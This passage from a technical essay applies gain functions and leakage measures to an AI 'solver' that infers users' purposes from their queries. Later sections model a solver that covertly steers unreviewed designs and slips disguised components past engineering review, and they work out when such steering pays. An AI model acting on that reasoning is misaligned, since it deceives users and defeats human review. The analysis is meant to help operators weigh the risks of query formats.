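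Shannon leakage takes more work, and Alvim and colleagues obtained it in 2014 by changing what counts as a guess. Instead of naming a secret, the observer announces a forecast, which is a full set of probabilities q(x) for the secrets. The payoff is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the true one:

g(q, x) = log₂ q(x)

This is the *logarithmic score*. It is highest, at 0, when the forecast gave the truth a probability of 1, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches 0.

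An observer whose actual probabilities are p(x) expects a score of Σₓ p(x) log₂ q(x). Gibbs' inequality states that no forecast does better than q = p, so the observer does best to report its probabilities honestly. The expected score is then Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is −H(X), the entropy with its sign reversed. After the output it is −H(X|Y). The additive leakage is

−H(X|Y) − (−H(X)) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = I(X;Y)

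which is Shannon leakage. In the running example, a forecast of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 scores −1.295 on average. With format A the solver can revise its forecast after each query, and the average rises to −1.190. The improvement is the same 0.106 bits as before.

This gain function is unusual because it needs infinitely many guesses, one for every possible forecast or at least for an infinite list of them, and because it puts no limit on losses. A solver that gave an unreviewed design a probability of one in a million would lose about 20 points if that turned out to be the purpose, and a solver that had ruled it out would lose infinitely many. Alvim and colleagues limit most of their 2014 paper to finite sets of guesses, which excludes Shannon leakage.

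The infinite number of possible forecasts also explains why Shannon leakage is zero only if the query and purpose are independent. Each set of probabilities has its own best forecast, so any query that shifts the probabilities, even slightly, changes the best forecast. The leakage is then positive by the zero-leakage theorem.

A further inference, not a result from these papers, is that Shannon leakage in bits would be a good guide to what a predictor gains from its users' queries but a poor guide to what a planner gains. Developers train language models to predict text, and the usual penalty for a poor prediction is *log loss*, the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. If training rewarded a solver in this way for predicting users' purposes, the Shannon leakage of a query format would be exactly the solver's average gain from reading a query. In practice, training scores predictions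 of text, so a model benefits from knowing the purpose only as far as the purpose affects the words that follow. A solver that plans, however, has a limited number of possible actions, and it gains from a query only if the query changes which action is best.

### The ratio and the difference

For a given prior and gain function, multiplicative and additive leakage always rank two formats in the same order. The prior g-vulnerability is the same for both formats, so the format with the higher posterior g-vulnerability has both the higher ratio and the higher difference. An operator who only wants to know which format is worse for one set of users and one assumed aim can use either measure.

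The choice between ratio and difference matters when the starting points differ, as in the password database. The ratio is 2¹⁰ for both the observer who wants everything and the one who wants any password, but the difference is less than 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ for the first and about 0.999 for the second. The 2014 paper by Alvim and colleagues gives a more extreme case, in which the chance of success rises by a factor of 2³⁰⁰, from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, but is still too small to matter in practice.

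The difference can also mislead. Rises from 0.000001 to 0.300001 and from 0.4 to 0.7 are both 0.3, but the first turns a hopeless attack into a promising one. Alvim and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that leakage is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large.

They also show that multiplying all the payoffs by a positive constant multiplies the difference by that constant and leaves the ratio unchanged. Adding a constant to every payoff changes the ratio but not the difference. The penalty scoring in the running example could instead award 1 for a correct guess, 0 for no guess and −1 for a wrong one without changing the solver's choices. These payoffs are double the original ones, minus 1.

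| Payoffs (correct, none, wrong) | V_g before | V_g after A | V_g after B | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Difference for A | Difference for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.070 bits | 0.433 bits | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.379 bits | 1.632 bits | 0.06 | 0.42 |

The differences have doubled, as expected when the units change. The ratios have grown much more, but only because the starting payoff is now closer to zero. For the 64-bit secret, the starting payoff on the new scale is exactly zero, so the ratio is undefined.

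The ratio therefore suits payoffs with a natural zero, such as a chance of success, and the difference suits payoffs in a meaningful unit. When payoffs are in money, the difference is the amount the observer can expect to earn by looking at the output, which they can compare with the cost of the attack.

The difference is also useful when a solver has aims of its own. If the solver gets a fixed bonus for one particular secret whatever it guesses, its expected payoff rises equally before and after the output, so the additive leakage stays the same. A solver might do better with some kinds of user whatever it did, but that advantage would not count as leakage, because the query does not help the solver obtain it.

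### Can an analyst get any number by choosing g?

One objection to gain functions is that they are too flexible, since a large leakage might reflect only the analyst's choice of payoffs. The objection is correct about the size of the leakage. Doubling the payoffs doubles the additive leakage, and lowering them all until the starting payoff is nearly zero makes the multiplicative leakage as large as the analyst likes.

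The 2019 axiomatization by Alvim and colleagues addresses a different part of the objection, which is whether gain functions allow unreasonable ways of measuring. It asks which functions of the observer's probabilities deserve to count as measures of vulnerability, and it starts from two conditions. Continuity requires that a tiny change in the probabilities make only a tiny change in the vulnerability. Convexity is easiest to see in a game. Someone tosses a coin to choose between two lists of passwords and then draws a password from the chosen list. An observer who knows how the coin landed should expect to do at least as well as one who does not. In symbols, for any two sets of probabilities π₁ and π₂ and any weight a between 0 and 1,

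V(aπ₁ + (1 − a)π₂) ≤ aV(π₁) + (1 − a)V(π₂)

Alvim and colleagues prove that the functions that satisfy both conditions are exactly the prior g-vulnerabilities that are finite and never negative. For this result, they allow infinitely many guesses and negative payoffs. Requiring finiteness excludes cases such as unlimited betting at even odds on which of two secrets is true, where any departure from 50–50 would make the vulnerability infinite.

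With only two possible secrets, the proof can be drawn as a graph. The horizontal axis is the probability of one secret, from 0 to 1, and each guess's expected payoff is a straight line. The observer always chooses the guess with the highest line, so the g-vulnerability is the upper edge of all the lines, which is always convex. Conversely, any continuous convex curve is the upper edge of its own tangents. Each tangent defines a guess, whose payoffs for the two secrets are the tangent's heights at the two ends of the axis. If the observer must make one guess, the curve is a V, which needs only two lines. Entropy with its sign reversed is a smooth curve that needs infinitely many, and its tangents become ever steeper towards the ends, which causes the unlimited losses.

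The theorem does exclude some measures an operator might choose, such as counting a user's purpose as exposed exactly when the solver gives some purpose a probability of at least 0.5. In the running example, every user then starts out exposed, because a classroom exercise has a probability of 0.6. After a detailed query in format A, the highest probability is 0.429, so 42% of users stop being exposed. By this measure, the query appears to protect users on average, even though it tells the solver more about them. The measure is neither continuous nor convex, and no gain function produces it.

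Either of two other conditions can justify requiring convexity. Alvim and colleagues show that, if the posterior vulnerability is the average over outputs, convexity is equivalent to leakage never being negative. It is also equivalent to the *data-processing inequality*, which states that an observer cannot learn more from an output after someone else has processed it without consulting the secret. Anyone who accepts averaging, continuity and either of these conditions is therefore implicitly using a gain function, even if they report bits to avoid choosing payoffs.

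Averaging is the most questionable assumption, because it gives almost no weight to an output that reveals everything but rarely occurs. A cautious operator could use the worst output instead. For one guess in format A, this would compare the prior 0.6 with the 0.724 that follows a bare query, and the result would rise from zero to 0.271 bits. Alvim and colleagues also analyse this version and find that a weaker form of convexity plays the role that convexity plays under averaging.

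Other researchers have changed how the observer averages its payoffs. *α-leakage* is a family of measures that includes Shannon leakage at α = 1 and min-entropy leakage at α = ∞. Zarrabian and Sadeghi knew of no gain function in the standard framework for the measures between these two. They obtained these measures by replacing ordinary averages with *Kolmogorov–Nagumo means*, which transform each value, average the results and transform back. With a logarithm as the transformation, equal chances of 1 and 0.25 are worth 0.5 to the observer instead of 0.625, so this could describe a solver that dislikes risk. In *Kolmogorov–Nagumo Mean Frameworks for Conditional Entropy*, Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026) find that, under certain conditions, using these means in an earlier general framework for entropies yields no measures that ordinary averaging could not. But a version of gain functions built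 on these means represents at least one measure that the earlier framework cannot.

Even with these results, an analyst can still choose payoffs to suit a conclusion. An operator who wanted to call format A harmless could assume one compulsory guess, report a leakage of zero and satisfy every axiom. The payoff table would at least show the assumption, and a critic who thought the solver might decline to guess could add a row for that option and recalculate.

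## Gain functions for guessing a purpose and for ranking hypotheses about it

A solver might only try to work out what its user is doing. Its guess then doesn't affect the user, so the gain function only has to measure how good the guess is. A guess can be partly right by identifying the general type of purpose, coming close to the true purpose, or including it in a short list. Each of these needs a different table of payoffs.

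### Guesses that are sets of purposes

The simplest tables contain only ones and zeros, and Kawamoto and colleagues call them *binary* gain functions. The analyst lists the sets of purposes that the solver may choose from. A chosen set w then earns

g(w, x) = 1 if x is in w, and 0 otherwise

The list determines what the solver is trying to learn. If each set contains one purpose, the gain function is the identity gain function behind min-entropy leakage. If the sets don't overlap and together cover every purpose, they form a *partition*, and the solver is guessing a category. A partition into two blocks represents a yes-or-no question. Overlapping sets describe a solver for which any one of several facts would be enough.

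| What the solver wants | Guess | If classroom exercise | If product under review | If built without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact purpose | Classroom exercise | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Product that engineers will review | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | Design built without review | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Category | An exercise | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Something people will build | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes-or-no property | Built without review | 0 | 0 | 1 |
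| | Anything else | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any one true fact | Somebody will build it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | No engineer will review it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The exact-purpose table fits a solver that uses its guess to look up a file, where any wrong entry is useless. It misleads when the analyst's list separates purposes that the solver doesn't need to tell apart. Suppose the analyst replaces "classroom exercise" with 20 separate courses, each with a probability of 0.03, whose students all phrase their queries alike. The chance of one correct guess under format B then rises only from 0.30 to 0.32, and the leakage drops from 0.433 bits to 0.093, even though the users and their queries haven't changed.

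A partition solves this problem because the analyst can put the 20 courses back into one block and recover the original figure. It suits a solver that treats everyone in a category alike. But the table ignores differences within a block. In the running example, a quarter of the things people will build go ahead without review. Under format A, that share falls to about 6% after a bare query and rises to 37.5% after a detailed one. A solver scored only on the category gains nothing from knowing this.

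A yes-or-no table on review suits an observer with a single question to settle, and it works best when the two answers are about equally likely. Here only one user in ten builds without review, so the solver starts with a 0.90 chance of being right if it always answers "anything else". A query changes that answer only if it raises the probability of a design built without review above one half. A detailed query in format A raises it to 0.214, so it adds no gain, just as a positive result in the earlier cancer test did not change the best guess. If the user sends three detailed queries about one project, and their wording is independent given the purpose, the probability reaches 0.576 and the answer changes.

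Overlapping sets fit an observer like the one who would accept any user's password. A solver looking for any true statement about a user could choose its most probable candidate. But the candidates may include a statement that is true of nearly everyone, which would hide other leakage. If 98% of users want an answer by the end of the week, and the analyst lists that as a fact worth guessing, the solver can always choose it. The multiplicative leakage then can't exceed 0.029 bits, even if the queries expose much rarer facts.

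### Credit for coming close

All these tables treat a guess as right or wrong. A solver that is trying to estimate the load a structure must carry would find a figure 2% too high nearly as useful as the true one. The 2012 paper that introduced gain functions handles this with a distance d(w, x) between the guess and the truth, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

g(w, x) = 1 − d(w, x)

The paper gives two examples of how much this can matter. Each has three secrets, with x₂ and x₃ only 0.02 apart and x₁ at the maximum distance from both.

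| Guess | If x₁ | If x₂ | If x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.98 | 1 |

In one example, three secrets x₁, x₂ and x₃ are equally likely, and the channel gives one output for x₁ and x₂ and another for x₃. An observer with one all-or-nothing guess doubles its chance of success from 1/3 to 2/3, so the min-entropy leakage is 1 bit. If near misses earn credit, guessing x₂ earns 0.98 when the secret is x₃ and nothing when it is x₁. The observer can then expect (0 + 1 + 0.98) ÷ 3 = 0.66 by guessing x₂ before it sees any output. After it sees the output, it can expect 2/3, with each output contributing 1/3. The leakage is log₂((2/3) ÷ 0.66), or only about 0.0145 bits, because the channel separates x₂ from x₃, which are nearly the same, but doesn't separate x₁ from x₂, which have nothing in common.

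The other example gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The channel outputs y₁ in 60% of cases of x₁ and y₂ in all other cases, so the joint probabilities with y₂ are 0.24, 0.2 and 0.2. The best all-or-nothing guess is still x₁ after either output, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. With credit for near misses, guessing x₂ after y₂ contributes 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.396 to the expected gain, compared with 0.24 for x₁.

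| | Channel that separates x₂ from x₃ | Channel that hints at x₂ or x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing guess, before | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| All-or-nothing guess, after | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Credit for near misses, before | 0.660 | 0.600 |
| Credit for near misses, after | 0.667 | 0.756 |
| Distance-based leakage | 0.0145 bits | 0.333 bits |

So the two measures rank the examples in opposite orders, and the distances determine which secrets count as nearly the same. Distances are easy to choose for a load in kilonewtons but harder to choose for purposes, because purposes that sound alike can have very different consequences.

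### What distance between goals should mean

Machine learning researchers have faced a similar problem with *reward functions*, which represent an agent's goal by giving a number to each step the agent might take. When an algorithm infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, researchers want to know how far it is from the true one. Comparing the numbers directly does not work. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the goal unchanged, but a large enough multiplier makes the numerical difference arbitrarily large. A reward function with tiny values is also numerically close to its own negative, although the two represent opposite goals.

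*Potential shaping* also changes the reward without changing the goal. It gives each state s a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the agent's discount factor. When the discounted rewards along a route are summed, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. In the long run, the total changes only by an amount that depends on the starting state, so the best actions stay the same.

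Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores both changes. It first converts each reward function to a standard form without potential shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of steps, and the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent goals and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues compared two goals on a small grid. One rewards following a path, and the other also penalizes falling off a cliff beside it. Both goals have the same best policy, or rule for choosing actions, if the agent always moves where it intends to. If it might slip, the cliff makes a detour worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the goals is 0.27, even though an observer who watched only agents that never slip could not tell them apart.

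Such differences are worth counting because circumstances change. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, while an AI system has learned the ranking A, C, B. Both choose A while it is open. If A closes, the system goes to C, the user's least favourite place. A solver's wrong guess at a user's goal could likewise fit every query so far and fail on the next.

EPIC is meant to apply whatever the environment, while STARC, which is a family of distances, depends on the environment the agent is in. Two goals have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they put all possible policies in the same order in that environment. Skalse and colleagues also relate the distance to *regret*, which is what the true goal loses when someone switches to a policy that the other goal likes at least as well. They divide regret by the gap between the best and worst results possible under the true goal. For fixed positive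 constants L and U,

L × distance ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × distance

A small distance therefore guarantees that confusing the goals does little harm, and a large one guarantees that it could do a lot. Gleave and colleagues had already shown that no distance can guarantee harm in every environment, because confusing the goals does no harm if each next state is random whatever the agent does. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment.

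Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. This suggests that STARC better predicts the regret from acting on the wrong goal, at least where the environment is known. However, the distances can be hard to estimate. In a simulated robot-arm task, they estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent goals, on a scale from 0 to 2, when the true distance was 0. They note that the estimates still ranked the goals correctly, which was enough for their purposes. But a gain function also depends on the size of each distance, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so an error that large would remove nearly half the credit for a perfect guess.

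The published distances need two other adjustments. Two uncorrelated goals have an EPIC distance of 0.71, so the formula 1 − D would give a solver 0.29 credit for a guess unrelated to the truth. EPIC and STARC distances are also symmetric, but mistaking an unreviewed design for a classroom exercise may be much worse than the reverse. A gain function can give these two mistakes different payoffs.

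A solver that is unsure between two goals might also guess a compromise between them. Whether that is a good hedge depends on whether the distance is *convex*, meaning that a blend of several guesses is never further from the truth than the guesses are on average. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who estimates a reward function over many rounds. If the distance is convex, the observer can turn those estimates into a single final one with a guarantee at least as strong. For a non-convex distance based on best responses, the paper's guarantee is weaker by a factor equal to the number of actions.

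The measured distance can also depend heavily on the data. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage that matches the true one everywhere except near one remote state, where it gives a higher reward. The EPIC distance between the two was 0.00005 on steps taken by an expert, who almost never goes near that state, but 0.397 on steps from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, describe how few transitions an observer may see. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable moves from one square to another, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their distance is less affected by such gaps. In one experiment, they inferred reward functions from agents' behaviour and used the distances to classify the agents, which is fairly close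 to what a solver curious about its users would do.

None of this work measures distances between the purposes of people who ask technical questions, so applying it to a solver takes some judgement. The main decision is probably which outcomes to compare. A student and a builder who ask for the stress in a beam both want the correct figure and would rank the possible answers similarly. If the comparison covers only those answers, the distance between the two purposes is close to zero, so any guess earns nearly full credit and the leakage is also close to zero. If the comparison includes what happens after a wrong answer, the distance is large.

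In the running example, a reviewed product and an unreviewed design are like the path and the cliff in that they differ mainly if something goes wrong. An analyst could reuse the distance of 0.27, so that confusing these two purposes gets a gain of 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, and give no gain for confusing either with a classroom exercise.

### Short lists and rankings

A solver that can check its guesses can succeed even if its first guess is wrong. The *k-tries* gain function lets it name up to k purposes and has a value of 1 if the true one is among them, and 0 otherwise. This is another binary gain function, and its possible guesses are all the sets of at most k purposes. The solver's best strategy is to name the k most likely purposes, so the g-vulnerability is the sum of their probabilities.

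| Guess, with two tries | If classroom exercise | If product under review | If built without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise or reviewed product | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exercise or unreviewed design | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reviewed product or unreviewed design | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The solver could also name only one purpose, but that never does better. The table fits a login page that locks after a fixed number of attempts, or a solver that may ask its user to confirm two suggestions. It is misleading if a wrong suggestion makes the user suspicious, because it gives no penalty for mistakes. It also becomes uninformative as k approaches the number of purposes. With three tries at three purposes, the solver is always right, so the leakage is zero whatever the queries reveal.

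Often there is no natural limit on the number of tries. Alvim and colleagues showed in 2014 how to score a complete ranking instead. Each guess is a *permutation*, a list of all the purposes in some order, and its gain is minus the position of the true purpose. The gain is −1 if the true purpose is first and −3 if it is third.

| Order of the list | If classroom exercise | If product under review | If built without review | Expected payoff before the query |
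|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, reviewed, unreviewed | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Exercise, unreviewed, reviewed | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1.7 |
| Reviewed, exercise, unreviewed | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1.8 |
| Unreviewed, exercise, reviewed | −2 | −3 | −1 | −2.2 |
| Reviewed, unreviewed, exercise | −3 | −1 | −2 | −2.3 |
| Unreviewed, reviewed, exercise | −3 | −2 | −1 | −2.5 |

The best list always ranks purposes from most to least likely. If a less likely purpose is directly above a more likely one, swapping them increases the expected payoff.

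With the best list, the expected position of the truth is the *guessing entropy*, the average number of guesses needed to find the secret by trying values one at a time. The fall in guessing entropy when the observer sees the output is the additive leakage under this gain function. Alvim and colleagues suspect that no gain function gives this fall as a multiplicative leakage.

Guessing entropy combines the results for every number of tries. The position of the truth is 1, plus 1 if the first guess fails, plus 1 if the first two fail, and so on. In the running example, one guess succeeds with probability 0.60 and two with probability 0.90, so the expected position is 1 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 1.50.

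This gain function suits a solver that will keep checking hypotheses until it finds the right one. It is less suitable for a solver with limited time and a long list, because it counts moving the right hypothesis from 900th place to 800th a hundred times as much as moving it from second to first. A solver that has time to check only five candidates gains nothing from the larger move.

### How a ranking differs from a set of probabilities

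A ranking shows which hypotheses are more likely than others but not by how much. The logarithmic score, which yields Shannon leakage, requires the solver to give each hypothesis a probability. It rewards *calibration*. For example, of the hypotheses to which a calibrated solver gives a probability of 0.2, about 20% turn out to be true.

A solver can rank well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose that, before it sees a query, a solver gives the three purposes probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 instead of the correct 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The order is right, so its list still has an expected payoff of −1.5, but its average logarithmic score falls from −1.295 to −1.749. A solver can also be perfectly calibrated over its whole population of users without learning anything about any of them, if it ignores every query and always reports 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

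An example by Américo and colleagues shows which changes in probability can improve a ranking. Three secrets have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a channel has four possible outputs. The last column, calculated here from their figures, gives each output's contribution to the fall in guessing entropy.

| Output | Chance of this output | Probabilities afterwards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
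| y₁ | 1/3 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.083 |
| y₂ | 17/36 | 12/17, 3/17, 2/17 | 0 |
| y₃ | 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 |
| y₄ | 1/36 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.056 |

Output y₂ raises the probability of the leading hypothesis from 50% to about 71%, and y₃ rules out the last one. Neither adds to the gain, because the original order is still as good as any other. Only y₁ and y₄ give the observer a reason to reorder its list, and together they reduce the expected position from 1.667 to 1.528.

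The probabilities would let the observer calculate its best choice under any gain function, while a ranking would often not be enough. For example, in the earlier table that gave a gain of 0.5 for declining to guess, the solver should decline when its leading hypothesis has a probability below one half, which it could not determine from a ranking alone.

### Guessing and ranking under formats A and B

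The table below applies each gain function to the two query formats. The figures are g-vulnerabilities, except in the last row, which gives the expected position of the truth, where lower is better for the solver.

| What the solver is trying to do | Before the query | After format A | After format B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the exact purpose | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Tell an exercise from something people will build | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
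| Say whether a design is unreviewed or not | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| State either of the two facts | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Name the purpose, with 0.73 for a near miss | 0.60 | 0.636 | 0.847 |
| Include the purpose in two guesses | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Rank the purposes (expected position) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.27 |

Format A has so many zeros because its queries change the probabilities of the hypotheses but not their order. After either query, a classroom exercise is still the most likely, a reviewed product second and an unreviewed design last. The best single guess, the best pair and the best ranking depend only on that order, so by the zero-leakage theorem the solver gains nothing from reading the query.

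The order also explains two less obvious zeros. Both listed facts are true of an unreviewed design, so the choice between them depends only on whether an exercise is more likely than a reviewed product, which it always is. An unreviewed design is also the least likely of the three hypotheses, so its probability never exceeds one third and the solver never has reason to give it as an answer.

The category is different because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the purposes in it. After a detailed query in format A, a reviewed product and an unreviewed design have a combined probability of 0.571, compared with 0.429 for an exercise. The solver changes its answer to "something people will build", and its chance of being right rises from 0.60 to 0.66. Credit for near misses can have a similar effect. If confusing the two kinds of building project earns a credit of c, guessing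 a reviewed product after a detailed query contributes 0.15 + 0.09c, compared with 0.18 for an exercise, so the solver gains from format A only if c is above one third. With the borrowed distance, c is 0.73 and the gain is positive. An analyst who considered the two purposes more than two thirds of the maximum distance apart would report zero gain.

Format B does change the order. After a detailed query, a reviewed product moves into first place, which accounts for most of the improvement in the table. A bare query has a smaller effect, putting an unreviewed design (0.081) just above a reviewed product (0.048). A solver with two guesses therefore changes its second guess, and its chance of success rises from 0.90 to 0.92. But the probability of an unreviewed design never exceeds 0.132, so there is no gain on the yes-or-no question about review here either.

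Format B leaks at least as much as format A under every gain function in the table. But like the two standard measures, these functions assign no extra gain for being right about an unreviewed design.

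## Gain functions for a solver that acts on what it learns

A solver can use what it learns about its user to change its answer, and its payoff may then depend less on guessing the purpose correctly than on what happens to the answer. Gain functions cover this case because w does not have to be a guess. If w is an action, the g-vulnerability is the expected payoff of a solver that acts as well as its knowledge allows, and additive leakage is the amount the query adds to that payoff. Decision theorists call this increase the *value of information*, and they were calculating it about half a century before security researchers introduced gain functions.

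### Leakage as the value of information

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) asked when a statistician should prefer one experiment to another. In his framework, an experiment gives the probability of each observation under each possible state of the world, so it is the same kind of table as a channel. An action is a list of losses, one for each state, or equivalently one row of a gain function with the signs reversed. The statistician picks an action after making the observation.

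Blackwell used a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman that does not depend on which actions are available. One experiment is *more informative* than another if, for every possible set of actions, it lets the statistician achieve every combination of expected losses that the other does. If someone who has the result of experiment α can imitate experiment β by scrambling that result at random, without looking at the true state, then α is more informative than β. In 1951 Blackwell could prove the converse only for problems with two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with a proof for any experiments with finitely many outcomes, and removes the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

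For many pairs of experiments, neither is more informative than the other, so the choice between them depends on the payoffs. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out the calculation for business decisions. The decision maker finds the act with the highest expected utility for each possible result of an experiment, then averages those utilities over the results. This average is the posterior g-vulnerability. Choosing an act immediately, which they treat as a "null" experiment, gives the prior g-vulnerability.

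| Decision theory | Quantitative information flow | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Secret x | The user's purpose |
| Experiment | Channel | Query format |
| Act | Guess or action w | How the solver answers |
| Utility | Gain g(w, x) | What that answer is worth to the solver |
| Expected utility of choosing at once | Prior g-vulnerability | Payoff without reading the query |
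| Expected utility of choosing after the result | Posterior g-vulnerability | Payoff after reading the query |
| Average value of the information | Additive leakage | What reading the query adds |

Raiffa and Schlaifer define the value of a result as the increase in utility from learning it and changing one's choice. A result that doesn't change the choice has no value, which is the zero-leakage theorem stated in terms of decisions.

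An experiment is worth doing if its value exceeds its cost, and Alvim and colleagues apply the same test to an attack when payoffs are in money. A solver gives up almost nothing to get queries, because users send them anyway. Its main downside is the risk of acting on them, which the gain function can include as a loss.

Payoffs don't have to be in money. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug, who counts the patients cured both during the trial and as a result of the eventual decision. A scientist might measure errors by the number of extra observations that would be worth making to avoid them. The calculation needs only a common unit in which gains and losses add up. In the example below, the unit is one successful attempt to steer a design that nobody reviews.

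### When steering pays

Suppose the solver in the running example prefers one design to the others, for reasons that have nothing to do with the user. It can steer the user towards that design or answer without steering. Steering gains 1 if nobody reviews the design. If someone does review it, steering loses 0.2, because a teacher or an engineer may notice something odd and trust the solver less.

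| Action | If classroom exercise | If product under review | If built without review | Expected payoff before the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.08 |
| Answer straight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the purpose is a design built without review, the expected payoff from steering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.2 = 1.2p − 0.2

This is positive only if p is greater than 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 1/6. The prior probability is 0.1, so without a query the solver answers straight and its g-vulnerability is 0.

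| Query | Probability of no review | Better action | Contribution to the expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format A, bare | 0.017 | Answer straight | 0 |
| Format A, detailed | 0.214 | Steer | 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.024 |
| Format B, bare | 0.081 | Answer straight | 0 |
| Format B, detailed | 0.132 | Answer straight | 0 |

Of 1,000 queries in format A, 420 are detailed, and the solver steers all the users who sent them. It succeeds with 90 of them and fails with 330, for a net gain of 90 − 66 = 24. The additive leakage is therefore 0.024 per query. In format B, neither query makes steering worthwhile, so the leakage is 0.

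Both standard measures rank the formats in the opposite order. Format B mostly reveals whether the user has a classroom exercise or a product under review, and this solver treats those two purposes alike. It acts only on the probability of the rarest purpose, which format A changes much more than format B does.

Multiplicative leakage can't rank the two formats here, because the prior g-vulnerability is 0 and the ratio is therefore undefined for both. This problem is likely to be common for solvers of this kind, because leaving the user alone has a gain of 0 and is often the best choice until the solver has evidence.

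Raiffa and Schlaifer also calculate the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning the true state for certain, and no experiment can be worth more than this. A solver that always knew the purpose would steer only the one user in ten who builds without review, for an expected payoff of 0.1. Format A gives the solver about a quarter of that. An operator can calculate this limit from the prior and the payoffs alone, without knowing how users phrase their queries.

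### How the penalty changes the result

If the penalty for failed steering is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the threshold falls from 1/6 to 1/11, or about 0.091. The prior probability of 0.1 is above this threshold, so without a query the solver steers everyone, with an expected payoff of 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. Queries now help the solver by revealing when not to steer. In both formats, it answers bare queries without steering and steers after detailed ones. Its expected payoff rises to 0.057 in format A and 0.017 in format B, so the leakage is 0.047 in A and 0.007 in B.

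The same calculation for a range of penalties gives these results:

| Loss if steering fails | Choice without a query | Leakage, format A | Leakage, format B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Steer | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Steer | 0.0185 | 0 |
| 0.10 | Steer | 0.0470 | 0.0070 |
| 0.111 (1/9) | Either | 0.0533 | 0.0133 |
| 0.15 | Answer straight | 0.0405 | 0.0005 |
| 0.20 | Answer straight | 0.0240 | 0 |
| 0.30 | Answer straight | 0 | 0 |

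Leakage is highest when the penalty is 1/9, because the solver is then undecided without a query and evidence helps it most. Leakage is positive only if the solver's threshold lies between the two probabilities that the queries can produce. This requires a penalty between about 0.018 and 0.273 in format A, and between 0.088 and 0.152 in format B.

The leakage is zero at both the top and bottom of the table because the query makes no difference to the solver's choice, but the solver steers nobody when the penalty is 0.30 and everyone when it is 0.01. Additive leakage measures only what the query adds to the solver's payoff, which can differ from what users lose. An operator who wanted to prevent steering would have to look at the solver's choices as well as the leakage.

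The ranges also show how large the expected penalty must be in each format before the solver has no reason to steer anyone. It must exceed 0.273 in format A but only 0.152 in format B. The operator might be able to raise the penalty by checking more of the answers that go to classrooms and companies.

### Help and harm in the same format

A solver can also use the user's purpose to give a better answer. A student may need to see each step of the working, engineers may want figures in a form they can check, and someone who builds without review may need a larger safety margin. *Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges this benefit. An explicit specification usually leaves out some things people care about, and a system without a model of people has less information to fill the gaps with.

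Suppose a helpful solver gains 1 if its answer fits the user's purpose and 0 otherwise. This is the identity gain function with each guess replaced by a way of answering. The solver fits its answer to the most likely purpose, so reading the query adds nothing in format A and 0.21 in format B, the same as for guessing.

So format B is more useful for this helpful aim and safer against the solver whose goal is to steer unreviewed designs. An operator who chose the format with fewer bits would get format A, which is worse on both counts.

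A different harmful aim reverses the advantage. Suppose the solver wants to put a component of its choice into a mass-produced product and can disguise the component well enough to pass review. If it acts, it gains 1 when the user's purpose is a product that engineers will review and loses 1 otherwise, so it acts only if the probability of that purpose is above one half. In format A, this probability never exceeds 0.357. In format B, a detailed query raises it to 0.711, and the solver's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.27 − 0.11 = 0.16.

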